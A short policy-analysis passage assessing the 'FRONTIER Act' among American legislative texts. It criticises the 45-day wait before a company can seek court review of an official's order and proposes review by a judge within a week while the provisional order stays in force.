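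The FRONTIER Act is the best compromise among the American texts, because officials have to act in writing and the company does not need prior approval. Its worst gap is that the company must wait 45 days for court review. Congress could close this gap by letting the company go before a judge within a week of a provisional order, while keeping the order in force until the judge ruled. The public would be as safe as under the July text, and a Secretary with a grudge would have to defend the order before the company had lost most of the money it stood to lose.
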